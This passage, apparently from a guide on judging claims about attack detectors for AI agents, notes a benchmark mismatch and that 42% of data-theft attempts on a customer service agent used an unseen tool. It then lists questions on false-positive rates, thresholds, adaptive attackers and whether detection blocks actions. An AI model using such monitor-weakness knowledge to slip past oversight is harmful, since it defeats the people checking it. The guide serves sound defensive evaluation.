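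The harmless traces came from one benchmark and the attacks from another, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. For the customer service agent, 42% of the multi-step attempts to steal data failed because they used a tool that never appeared in its harmless traces, so a plain list of permitted tools would have stopped them too.

### Questions to ask about a claim

A reader who has to judge a vendor's or a paper's claim can start with these questions:

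- **How common were attacks in the test?** If the claim gives a detection rate and a false-positive rate, put them into the precision formula with a realistic attack rate. If it gives only AUROC or accuracy, ask for both rates.
- **Which harmless sessions did the test include?** Look for separate results on ordinary work, look-alikes and resisted attacks.
- **How many harmless sessions were there?** With no false alarms in *n* sessions, a true rate of about 3/*n* is still plausible.
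- **When did the developers set the threshold?** It should have been before they saw the test results.
- **What was new to the detector?** A strong result on familiar tools and one benchmark may not carry over to another company's agent.
- **Could the attackers adapt?** Ask what they knew about the defence, how many attempts they had, and whether any of them were people.
- **What did the protection cost?** Ask how many harmless tasks the agent finished, how long they took, and how many cases went to a person.
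- **Did the detector stop actions or only review them later?** A high detection rate on finished sessions doesn't mean the system would have stopped the email.
- **Can you try it on your own past sessions?** Keep the threshold fixed and count the alarms.
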